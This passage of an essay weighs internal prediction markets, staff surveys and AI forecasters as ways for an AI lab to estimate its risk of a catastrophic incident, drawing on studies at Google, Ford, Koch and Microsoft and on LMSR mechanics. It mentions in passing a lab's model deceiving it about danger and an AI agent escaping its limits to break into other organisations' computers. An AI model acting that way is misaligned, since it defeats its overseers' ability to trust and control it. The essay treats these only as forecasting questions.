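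Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using evidence that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With five people, it is 59%. If only a handful of staff could have seen an alarming test, Ana would often score better by leaving it out of her forecast.

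### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, keep the market but replace the outcome with its final price. People trade once each, in order, and after every trade the market closes with a fixed probability. If the final probability is r, someone who moved the price from "old" to "new" receives

b[r ln(new/old) + (1 − r) ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))].

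In the share form, a Yes share pays r dollars instead of $1 or nothing. If Ana buys 23,116 Yes shares for $90.50 to raise the price from 0.1% to 1%, and the market closes at 1%, her shares pay $231. She makes $141, the same as her expected profit in the ordinary market, but she receives it soon, doesn't need a catastrophe to win, and has no financial reason to cause one.

Ana could try to mislead the last trader, whose report determines her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by scoring her only if at least k people trade after her, each with evidence of their own. Their evidence then outweighs any false impression she created. The last k traders receive a fixed fee instead. If k is large enough, nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

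The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral, share a prior and have evidence that is independent given the outcome, so it doesn't cover Ana's discovery of a dangerous capability and Ben's discovery of a broken safeguard. It may also require more people than a lab has. For tests as informative as the two above, the formula gives a k of 36. Fewer might be enough, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

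A shared mistake is harder to guard against, because no outcome ever shows that the group was wrong. Suppose the true risk is 1%, but everyone except Ana trusts a flawed evaluation that puts it at 0.1%. If Ana raises the price to 1% and the others move it back, her shares pay $23 and she loses $67. In an ordinary market she would expect to gain $141, because her payment would depend on what happened. Traders could also agree on a false number. If the group raised the price to 10% and left it there, the sponsor would pay them $3,666, whatever the real risk was.

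The experimental evidence on markets that settle at their own closing price is thin. Lehmann reviews one study in which these markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary prediction markets, but many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules. In another study, with 78 people, these markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market. Lehmann concludes that it is too early to recommend such methods for business or policy, and that direct scoring is better whenever the truth will become known.

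Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor could have people it trusts trade last. A lab could give these places to outside experts who have full access to its evidence and own none of its shares. Staff would then earn money by predicting the experts' conclusions, which is safer than predicting one another's. But the experts would receive the same fee whether or not they looked hard for mistakes, and the final number would be no more accurate than their judgement.

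## What happened when organisations ran markets among their own staff?

Companies began trying internal prediction markets in the late 1990s. Strumpf (2009) reports in *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* that more than a hundred companies had run one by 2009, and that most of these markets used an automated market maker. The best-documented markets covered sales, deadlines, commodity prices and foreign affairs, not disasters at the company itself. They still show how coworkers trade and what managers do with the results.

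### Google, Ford and Koch

The most detailed study is *Corporate Prediction Markets*, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), which covers Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials. The 2013 draft names the third company as Koch Industries and gives the figures used here. Cowgill helped create Google's markets while he worked there.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
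| Period | April 2005 – September 2007 | May – December 2010 | March 2008 – January 2013 |
| Mechanism | Order book | LMSR | LMSR |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main topics | Company goals, product demand, deadlines | Weekly sales, appeal of new car features | Commodity prices, the economy, politics |
| Prizes | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | None, but the company publicised the best traders |

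Google's prizes were worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Koch paid nothing, yet 57 of the 58 people it invited took part, and they averaged 220 trades each. Interest and reputation can evidently replace part of a subsidy, at least when many questions close every month and traders soon learn how they did.

Staff at all three companies traded with play money, so the market maker's losses at Ford and Koch were in play money too. These markets therefore can't show what a larger b does when the sponsor has to pay for it. They also can't show whether the LMSR beats an order book, because the companies asked different questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and found the LMSR more accurate.

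Ford is the hardest test of accuracy, because it already had experts forecasting weekly sales and planned production around their figures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast for six vehicle models over 13 weeks with the market's forecast from just before the experts issued theirs. The market's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and result) was about 25% lower than the experts'. The p-value was 0.104, meaning that if the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

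The experts also had information that the market price didn't reflect. The combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales weighted the market at 0.67 and the experts at 0.38. If the same were true at a lab, the lab should keep its existing risk assessments alongside the market.

The statistical evidence from Google and Koch is stronger, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. Neither company had formal forecasts of the same quantities, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the thresholds that experts had chosen when setting up the questions. For example, a Google product manager would divide the possible number of Gmail users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The markets' squared error was lower than that of forecasts derived from these thresholds, by 27% at Google and 8–9% at Koch (p ≤ 0.002). However, someone setting up a market may put less effort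 into a forecast than someone whose job is to forecast sales.

Prices at Google and Koch were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 30%, for example, happened about 30% of the time. Ford's markets on car features were not well calibrated. In each one, staff bet on whether a feature, such as an in-car vacuum, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group, and the price started at 50%. Features that divided the staff kept mid-range prices but almost never reached the set level.

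These prices stayed too close to where they had opened. In the first two trades on each feature, a difference of one percentage point in price corresponded to a difference of about seven points in the success rate. After 25 trades, it still corresponded to 1.7 to 1.8 points. A b that was large compared with what people were willing to stake would have this effect. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz doubt that the market maker was the only cause, because the bias persisted even on features with plenty of both buyers and sellers.

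Ford's sales markets and most of Koch's ran on the same software without a similar problem, perhaps because the companies chose sensible opening prices. But Koch's prices on commodities, energy and eurozone politics stayed too close to their opening values.

Ford later began paying traders on its feature markets according to the final market price, as in a self-resolving market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't obtain the focus-group results for that period, so their study doesn't show whether those prices were accurate.

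### Optimism about the company's own projects

Many of the questions in Google's markets were about whether the company would meet a quarterly goal. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that shares in outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. When each trade was counted equally, the better outcome for Google in two-outcome markets had an average price of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time.

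In the 2013 draft, optimism was strongest about finishing projects on time, which traders overpriced by about 24 points. The draft found no clear bias on demand or product quality, and traders were slightly too pessimistic about outside news. Employees were therefore too optimistic mainly about things they controlled, which for a lab's staff would include whether its own safeguards hold.

Some Google employees may have bet on their own projects to impress managers, but evidence suggests that many really were too hopeful. Their optimistic bias was larger on days when Google's shares rose and on the day after, and then the effect vanished. A 2% rise added about four points to the bias. Real news about Google's prospects should have had a more lasting effect, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz think the cause was a change in mood across the company.

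Newly hired employees at Google were more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university, and they may have mistaken goals for forecasts. The company officially advised setting goals that staff would meet only 65% of the time.

Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and leaned towards optimism. Software engineers at headquarters who had worked at Google longer were less optimistic and made more money, as did people who had traded successfully before. The correction to this optimism therefore came largely from colleagues who knew enough to doubt a deadline but had less reason to defend it. Most engineers can judge whether a project is running late, but far fewer people outside Ana's team could tell that a model had a dangerous capability.

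The optimistic bias disappeared over the two and a half years of data, but more trading on a single question didn't remove it. The bias was close to zero in a question's first few trades and reached 16 points between the 101st and 200th. Only 46 questions had that many trades, so staff may simply have been more optimistic about the popular ones.

### Colleagues who sit together trade alike

Google also recorded where its employees sat, which let Cowgill and colleagues study how opinions spread. A trader was 12–20% more likely to be the buyer in a trade on an outcome if a colleague sitting ten feet away already held shares in it. The effect weakened with distance, and people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

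Google's employees in the US traded like the people who sat near them, and sitting together seems to have caused the similarity. Employees moved desks about every 90 days, and their trades resembled those of their current neighbours and their neighbours from three months earlier, but not those of people who would become their neighbours three months later. If like-minded people had chosen to sit together, their trades would probably have been similar before they became neighbours. People who consulted each other at work also traded alike, while friendship made little difference.

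This matters because averaging estimates reduces error only if the errors are at least partly independent. Suppose the errors in any two employees' estimates have a correlation of 0.3. The average of ten estimates is then only as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent ones, and using a hundred estimates raises that to only 3.3. The 0.3 is an illustration, because the Google study measured how similar people's trades were rather than their errors.

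Conversations between neighbours can also improve a forecast, as when Ana and Ben put together the dangerous capability and the broken safeguard over lunch. But if Ana persuades four neighbours that her test result is alarming, and all five then buy shares, the market could count one piece of evidence five times. Someone who saw only the price and the number of buyers couldn't tell which kind of conversation had taken place.

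The effect of seating may be weaker on questions central to people's work. Cowgill and colleagues note that many of Google's questions had little to do with traders' main jobs, so people may have discussed them only when it was easy. Safety researchers who spend all day on the same evaluations would have other ways to influence one another, such as shared reports and team meetings.

### Software deadlines at Microsoft

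Microsoft's internal markets resemble the proposed incident market because they used Hanson's logarithmic rule from 2003 to 2006, and because in many of them staff predicted bad news about their own work. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists 12 markets on product schedules and others on bugs, sales, hiring and financial results.

Berg, who helped to run Microsoft's markets, called those on schedules "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The date range with the highest price usually turned out to be right, and when it didn't, the right one was usually next to it. But he gave no accuracy scores, because there were too few results to calculate them properly, and often no other forecast to compare with the market's. His account shows that staff could predict delays, but not how much better they did than a manager would have.

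The forecasts caused trouble partly because everyone taking part could see them. A market could make it obvious that a project would be late before its managers had a plan for the delay. Managers of one project closed its market early. Berg wrote that good project managers were reluctant to treat a schedule as outside their control. He also reported a worry that a single employee could delay a project just enough to win a bet.

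A lab's managers would have similar reasons to dislike an incident market. If the market's estimate rose to 1%, staff would expect an explanation, and managers might not yet know why it had risen.

### A market among intelligence analysts

The US intelligence agencies ran a market on geopolitical questions, where staff traded shares using points with no cash value. Thousands took part, and several hundred traded regularly. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's prices with 41 reports by some of the agencies' leading experts.

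The reports expressed their forecasts in words, much as AI developers do when they call a risk "low". Stastny and Lehner turned these forecasts into 99 questions, posted them on the market and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities the forecasts implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened (counting an event as 100% if it occurred and 0% if it didn't), compared with 42 points for the probabilities inferred from the reports.

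Traders had newer information, because the agencies had published the reports at least 13 days before the questions opened. But the market's lead was smaller on the questions with the longest delays, and it remained when the analysts adjusted their readings of the reports for recent events.

*Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) uses the same data to challenge the comparison. The five analysts had also given their own forecasts before reading each report. The average Brier score (squared error) of these forecasts was 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After reading the reports, the analysts scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, but not significantly so. The market may therefore have beaten the reports mainly because it is hard to extract a probability from prose.

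The analysts also disagreed about what the prose meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their readings differed by 50 percentage points or more. This gives a lab that publishes its risk estimates in words a reason to use numbers, but it is much weaker evidence for using a market to produce them.

### Why did most companies stop?

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed companies' use of internal prediction markets for Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending, in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021). They found that most companies had used the markets only briefly. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended, and Google's first market closed after its main advocates left. The reviewers were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They recommended against internal markets in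 most cases, but the alternatives they listed included their own forecasting consultancy.

Questions that attract enough traders are hard to find. A good question has to interest employees, draw on something they know and matter to a decision. At Microsoft, uncontroversial questions often attracted few traders, while controversial ones upset managers, who might not allow such questions again. About a third of Google's questions were on subjects such as the quality of a *Star Wars* film, partly to keep people coming back.

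Employees' time can also cost far more than the prizes. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of 20 people, paid $50 to $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a market, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000. By comparison, Ana's warning would cost a lab with b = $10,000 an expected $141.

Managers' discomfort may explain more of the closures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Executives may prefer not to have their projects judged so early, or may already know about the problems and not want the whole staff to hear. Strumpf adds that middle managers normally decide what information reaches the top and will resist a market that threatens this role.

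Even markets that survive can have little influence. In 2020 Google employees started a new market, Gleangen, where people bet play money to compete for a place on a leaderboard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, it collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees in about a year. Its most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. The employees interviewed saw no sign that executives paid much attention to the results.

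Gleangen's creator, who later worked at the public forecasting site Metaculus, now thinks that weak demand for forecasts is a major obstacle. *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, their 2026 essay in Asterisk, says Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts with minimal effect on institutions.

Some markets did appear to influence decisions. Ford said it dropped an in-car vacuum and a bicycle carrier partly because of trading in its feature markets. At Google, prices correctly implied that the company would keep failing to hire a senior executive for a new project. After six quarters without a hire, another executive joked to staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans for the team and made the hire that quarter.

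A lab might have more use for the forecasts than most of these companies did. Anthropic already surveys staff for its published risk reports, so those reports would be an obvious place for a pooled estimate. Including it there would also give managers a stronger reason to worry about the result.

Companies with publicly traded shares also have to consider securities law. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said the questions Google most wanted to ask were too sensitive, because anyone who saw the prices could become an insider. Google therefore ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A sharp rise in the estimated risk of a catastrophe could be just as sensitive, and a listed AI developer might have to stop everyone who saw it from selling shares, or tell investors about it. The Google evidence also comes only from questions the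 company considered safe to ask, so it can't show how staff would trade when the price could affect their wealth.

### What does the record show about events below 5%?

At Google, traders set prices too low for extreme outcomes, meaning the best or worst of the possible answers to a question. When a question had five answers, experts had tried to make each about 20% likely. On these questions, the middle answer traded at an average of 30% and came true about 18% of the time. Both this bias and the optimism bias lowered the price of the worst answer. At the same price, it was underpriced by about 15 points more than a middle answer.

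If both biases carried over to an incident market, they would lower the estimated risk. The error would have to be smaller, because an estimate can't be 15 points below a 1% risk. Its direction might also differ, because research on public markets has found that traders overprice unlikely events that are far in the future, whereas Google's questions all closed within three months.

The calibration results also don't show how accurate the markets are at the low probabilities that a lab cares about. Cowgill and Zitzewitz grouped trades into bands of five percentage points, so the lowest band treats 0.1% and 4% alike. Stastny and Lehner's lowest band runs from 0 to 20%. One of the 33 events that the intelligence market put in that band happened, which is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. The reports did worse, as four of the 19 events that readers placed in the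 same band happened.

A lab would need a very long record to check prices near 0.1%. With about 300 independent questions at that price, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event if the true probability of each was 1%, and a 26% chance even if 0.1% was correct. Google took two and a half years to run 270 questions, nearly all about outcomes far more likely than 0.1%.

Such mistakes would barely affect the usual accuracy scores. Stating a 1% risk as 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, compared with the intelligence market's average of 0.188. A market could therefore forecast sales, deadlines and elections better than any expert and still misstate the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of ten.

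The most encouraging result from Google and Ford is that their markets improved with experience. Traders who had made money were more likely to stay than those who had lost it, and experienced traders bet against the biases. This worked because traders soon found out who had been right about Google's quarterly goals and Ford's weekly car sales.

If the incident is rare, the same process could make the market worse. People who wrongly push the number down from 1% to 0.1% almost always make money, so they would tend to stay. Ana, who was right to put the risk at 1%, would probably lose money year after year and might stop trading. Questions about minor incidents would give people results to learn from sooner, but someone good at predicting them may know little about what causes a catastrophe.

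## Does a market add anything to asking staff or asking an AI forecaster?

A lab could avoid driving out people like Ana by not making them trade. It could ask each employee for a probability in private and combine the answers, or it could ask an AI forecaster. Both are cheaper than a market, so a market is worth running only if it gives a better number.

### Groups of three

*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared several kinds of market, including an automated market maker, with individuals who reported alone to a scoring rule and with two ways of combining their reports. It used invented problems, which allow a fair comparison because the experimenters know the right answer. Groups of three worked on three linked variables, and groups of six on eight yes-or-no variables, which have 256 possible combinations.

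In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (2008), Healy, Ledyard and colleagues tested four methods of pooling estimates on groups of three students. In the easy problem, a coin came up heads either 20% or 40% of the time. Each student privately saw a few flips, and the group had to estimate the chance of heads. The hard problem used three coins, so each round of flips had eight possible results. Two of the coins were related, but the students didn't know which two.

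The four methods were an order book, a betting pool like those at racetracks, Hanson's market scoring rule and a poll. In the poll, students announced their estimates, saw the average and tried again, five times in all. They all received the same payment, which depended on the logarithmic score of the final average. The researchers measured how far each group's answer was from what someone who had seen every flip would calculate.

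| Method | Average error, easy problem | Average error, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

On the hard problem, the poll and the market scoring rule both clearly beat the order book. The poll had a smaller error than the market scoring rule on both problems, but chance could explain both differences (p = 0.098 and 0.32). The published article, *Prediction Markets* (2010), also reports that the poll beat the order book when information was complex.

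Each average comes from 32 rounds played by only four groups, so one confused student could affect it a lot. No method did well. In 41% of the easy rounds and 31% of the hard ones, the poll gave a better answer than an informed guess made before any flips. The market scoring rule did so in 36% and 25%.

Healy and colleagues think the poll did best partly because it averages reports. Under the market scoring rule, whoever moves last sets the group's answer. On the easy problem, the last report was worse than average in 18 rounds, and so was the group's answer. In the poll, the last report was worse than average in 28 rounds, but the group's answer was in only eight. Students in the poll also had no reason to mislead one another, because they shared the payment.

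In a lab, this kind of poll would give Ana a reason to overstate her estimate. Suppose nine colleagues say 0.1% and she believes 1%. If she writes 1%, the average rises only to 0.19%. She does better to write 9.1%, which brings the average to exactly 1%. If she is right, that average is correct and her colleagues gain as much as she does. But a manager who read the individual answers would think Ana far more alarmed than she is. Sharing also weakens her incentive, because if the lab divided the subsidy among ten people, she would expect to earn $14 for her evidence instead of $141.

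### Thousands of forecasters

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared markets with polls on a much larger scale, in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. More than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to order-book markets or to polls, forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions, when a warning would be most useful.

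*Crowd Prediction Systems* repeated the comparison with an LMSR on 136 questions. It also separated ordinary forecasters from elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. The scores below are Brier scores, which range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Forecasters | LMSR market | Team poll, weighted and recalibrated | Team poll, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 traders, 430 polled) | 0.215 | 0.203 | 0.228 |
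| Elite (122 traders, 139 polled) | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.166 |

The gap between markets and weighted polls could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Choosing better forecasters had a much clearer effect, cutting the error by about 21%. The simple average of two elite teams, 24 to 28 people, scored 0.176 on average, almost as good as the market with 122 elite traders. The comparison is imperfect because the elite forecasters were not randomly assigned, and people in the polls could talk to their teammates while traders worked alone.

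These results suggest that whom a lab asks matters more than whether those people trade. But the tournament identified its elite forecasters by scoring people on dozens of questions a season, which a lab can't do with catastrophes.

If a lab chooses a market, the tournament is evidence for using the LMSR rather than an order book. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, and a market among a few dozen employees would have far fewer.

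### A survey without b

Suppose ten employees answer the incident question on an anonymous form, and an analyst averages their log-odds:

pooled log-odds = w₁ × log-odds of answer 1 + … + w₁₀ × log-odds of answer 10,

where the weights w add up to 1. Neither b nor the opening probability appears. If all ten write 1%, the pooled number is 1%, whereas ten risk-averse traders who believed 1% would leave an LMSR with b = $10,000 at 0.22%. Nobody needs a deposit, so Ben can say that his colleagues are too worried without tying up $6,931. Managers also can't see a price jump on the afternoon that Ana finishes a test.

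However, b also affects a survey's result if the lab pays large sums for accuracy. If it pays each person b times the improvement in their log score over a forecast of 0.1%, they face the same bet as the first trader on an LMSR, and a risk-averse employee will shade her estimate toward 0.1% in the same way. If the lab splits the market's b of $10,000 into ten scoring rules with b = $1,000 each, someone who believes 1% and has a risk tolerance of $500 will report 0.22%. The survey and the settled market then give the same number, and the lab's largest possible loss is $69,078 in both cases.

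The survey removes b only if the payment doesn't depend on accuracy, or is too small for anyone to worry about risk. The tournament took roughly this approach. It gave a fixed gift certificate, worth $250 in most seasons, to everyone who made at least 25 forecasts, and ranked them by score on a leaderboard. A lab that did the same would have to rely on pride and professional duty to make people think hard.

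The analyst must also choose how much weight to give each answer, whereas in a market the weights depend on how much money each trader is willing to stake. In the next table, nine employees answer 0.1% and one, who has seen something alarming, answers 20%. A weight of 16 is about what the tournament's formula gave its most accurate ordinary forecaster, if the median forecaster's weight is set to 1.

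| How the analyst combines the answers | Pooled number |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% |
| Log-odds, with one of the nine calm employees counting 16 times | 0.12% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 0.17% |
| Simple average | 2.1% |
| Log-odds, with the alarmed employee counting 16 times | 3.3% |

An analyst working for the managers who saw the answers first could choose almost any number in this range. Averaging log-odds also lets one person greatly lower the pooled number by writing an implausibly small one. If nine people write 1% and one writes one in a billion, the pooled number falls to 0.20%, so the lab would need to set a minimum answer.

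The weights can be based on past accuracy, which polls measure more reliably than markets do. In the tournament, the correlation between ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 for polls and 0.20 for markets. A trader's ranking can depend on a single large bet.

### Correcting the number in the wrong direction

The tournament's analysts also made the pooled forecasts more extreme by multiplying their log-odds by 1.32 or 1.5. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so an average of their views tends to be too cautious. Multiplying the elite market's log-odds by 1.32 improved its Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. The researchers mention lowering b as another remedy for prices that are too cautious.

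The two remedies are closely related. If an LMSR opens at 50%, where the log-odds are zero, the weight on the opening probability shrinks the traders' average log-odds by a constant factor. Multiplying the market's log-odds by the inverse of that factor recovers the average. A multiplier of 1.32 would be exactly right if b were 32% of the traders' total risk tolerance and nothing else distorted the price.

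A lab that copied this method would make its number worse. Multiplying the log-odds of 0.22% by 1.32 gives 0.03%, although all ten employees believe 1%. The multiplication pushes the number away from 50%, but when the market opens at 0.1%, the correction has to push the number away from 0.1%.

The main drawback of a one-round survey is that staff can't learn from their colleagues, so the formula that combines their answers can't account for whether two answers of 1% are based on the same alarm or on separate ones. A second round, in which everyone reads the others' reasons and then answers again, would help. But a written reason may identify its author even if the form is anonymous.

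### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems can now do much of the work the tournament gave to people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares them with superforecasters, the tournament's name for its top forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares steadily improving models with human forecasts it collected only once, in 2024.

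A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem, because people and machines compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Here too, choosing good forecasters mattered more than having many, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In a separate Metaculus competition open to people and bots, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company.

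A forecaster can match the best people without beating a market. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had beaten that price by more than chance could explain.

These tests also provide little evidence that an AI can forecast events that depend on secret information. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench's sources as public prediction markets and databases of events, economic statistics and share prices. An AI forecaster that does well on the tests has shown that it can weigh public evidence, but not that it can guess the result of an unpublished safety test.

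Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, but describes two weaknesses that matter for an incident question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely an incident is if the lab releases a model. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. A forecaster that underestimates what next year's models can do may also underestimate the harm they could cause.

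### Should the AI replace the staff or go first?

The lab could use an AI forecast as the market's opening probability. If the market opened at an AI forecast of 0.5% instead of at 0.1%, ten risk-averse employees who believed 1% would move the price to 0.63% instead of 0.22%, with b still at $10,000. If 1% were correct, the sponsor's expected cost of moving the price there would fall from $141 to $19. The sponsor's bill would also measure what the staff added, because it depends only on how much the closing probability improves on the AI's. If the closing probabilities were no better than the AI's over many questions, the lab could drop the market and keep the AI.

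There is a stronger case for replacing the market with an AI forecaster. The lab could give the AI its test reports, security reviews and incident logs, and ask for a new estimate every week. The AI owns no shares and has no career to protect. It can also read about Ana's dangerous capability and Ben's broken safeguard together, so neither has to wait for the other to trade.

But someone has to choose the documents, and a manager who wanted a low number could leave some out. Ana may also know things she never wrote down, such as a suspicion that a test was too easy. If she thought her messages would feed a risk estimate, she might write down less. The lab also has to choose a model. If it worries that its own model is deceiving it, it can't rely on that model's estimate of the danger, and using a competitor's model could mean giving a rival its most sensitive safety findings.

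The best argument for a market is that it could draw out what staff know but haven't written down. The evidence for this is mixed. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. An AI forecaster with access to the lab's files might already supply most of the public information, and the market would recover only part of the private information.

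### When the traders are AI agents

Galanis's experiment with language models as traders shows how a market among AI agents can go wrong. In January 2026 he ran 3,500 markets with eight smaller or older models, and in April he ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. In each market, three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. Shares paid £1, and b was £100.

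The agents had to judge whether a company would reach a profit target, which depended on whether sales were high in each of three countries. In the easiest version, the company reached its target if sales were high in at least two countries, and each agent knew whether sales were high in one of the three. In the hardest, the company reached its target only if sales were high in exactly two countries. Each agent had one country in its name and knew only about sales in the other two.

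In the hardest version, sales were high in all three countries, so the right answer was no. Each agent saw two high results and gave the company a 50% chance. Perfect reasoners could still have solved the puzzle:

- If the first agent had seen two low results, it would have lowered the price to zero. A price of 50% shows that at least one was high.
- The second agent knows this. If the third country's sales had been low, it could have worked out the answer and moved the price to 0 or 100%. Leaving it at 50% shows that the third country's sales were high.
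- The third agent can then conclude that sales were high everywhere, and lower the price to zero.

The April models did no better than the January ones on this version. In January, more than 19% of the hardest markets ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain, while prices in the April models' markets more often stayed near 50%. That is a safer mistake, but a lab would find it hard to recognise, because a price that barely moves can mean either that the agents found nothing or that they couldn't work out what the others had found.

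Letting the agents post public comments didn't help, although they could have solved every version by sharing what they knew. Their comments were shorter than their private notes and left out much of the reasoning. A summary of what had worked in earlier markets made no difference either.

A lab has little reason to divide evidence among several AI agents and use a market to pool their estimates, because it can give all the evidence to one agent. A market among AI agents makes more sense if different companies own the agents and won't share their data.

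### What are labs known to do?

It isn't clear whether any AI developer has run a market among its staff on catastrophic incidents, since a company could do so without announcing it. In its survey of 16 employees, Anthropic asked what a model could do, not how likely an incident was.

Outsiders could run incident markets instead. Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind called for this in September 2026. Traders in a public market need not own the lab's shares or fear its managers, and regulators and customers could see the price. But the traders would mostly lack the lab's private evidence, and the people who have it may not be allowed to trade.

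Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on Polymarket and Kalshi. Bets about the latest OpenAI model totaled nearly $10 million. Barring these employees protects company secrets, but it also keeps the best-informed people out of the market. Galanis describes a study by Bossaerts and co-authors that examined LMSR markets outside the laboratory. Only a small minority of traders were informed, but markets with some informed traders forecast better than those with none.

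A public price may also be easy to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. A company that wanted to look safe, or a campaigner who wanted it to look dangerous, might therefore have a lasting effect on the price with a single trade.

If a lab ran its own market alongside a public one, the internal price would be valuable inside information. Suppose the staff market rises to 1% while the public price is still 0.1%. An employee who believed the internal price and could buy $1,000 of public Yes shares at 0.1% would expect to make $9,000, about 64 times what Ana expected to earn for supplying the evidence. The lab's betting rules would have to cover everyone who could see the internal price, including people who had never traded in the staff market.

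## How should a lab set the subsidy, the opening probability and the rules?

A lab running a staff market has to choose b before it knows who will trade. It wants to pay well for evidence, cap its possible loss and get a number close to what its staff believe. In the LMSR, b affects all three, so improving one usually makes another worse.

### A market that pays $500 for a warning

Suppose the lab thinks $500 is a fair reward for the work behind Ana's warning. The information gain from replacing 0.1% with a correct 1% is 0.01407, so b must be $500/0.01407, or about $35,500. The lab could then lose at most about $245,500, and Ana would win about $82,000 if an incident happened.

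If ten employees with a risk tolerance of $500 each trade in this market, the opening probability carries 35,500/(35,500 + 5,000), or 88%, of the weight. Even if all ten believe the probability is 1%, trading stops at 0.13%, close to the opening probability, although the lab has set aside a quarter of a million dollars.

Most of the staff wouldn't expect to make the $500 either. Ana can expect it only if she ignores risk and moves the price all the way to 1%. With a risk tolerance of $500, she buys 1,140 Yes shares for $1.16 and stops. Her expected profit is about $10, but because of the risk, the trade is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed $3.35. With b = $10,000, the trade would be worth $3.30 to her. No value of b could make it worth more than $3.37, because she wouldn't want more than 1,156 shares even if her purchases didn't move the price.

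A question with less extreme probabilities is much cheaper. For example, the lab could ask whether an AI agent that escapes its limits will break into another organisation's computers. Suppose this market opens at 10% and the right answer is 30%. The information gain is 0.154, eleven times as large, so b needs to be only about $3,250.

However, the sponsor cancels these bets if no agent escapes, so Ana expects the $500 only if one does. If the chance of an escape is 20%, she expects $100 beforehand, and the sponsor would have to make b five times as large to bring that back to $500.

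| | Incident question | Conditional question, if an escape is certain | Conditional question, if an escape has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening probability and right answer | 0.1% and 1% | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% |
| b needed for an expected $500 | $35,500 | $3,250 | $16,300 |
| Loss bound | $245,500 | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| Weight of the opening probability | 88% | 39% | 76% |
| Settled number if all ten believe the right answer | 0.13% | 20% | 13% |
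| Guaranteed sum a risk-averse Ana would accept instead of the bet | $3.35 | $52 | $11 |

### Matching b to the traders

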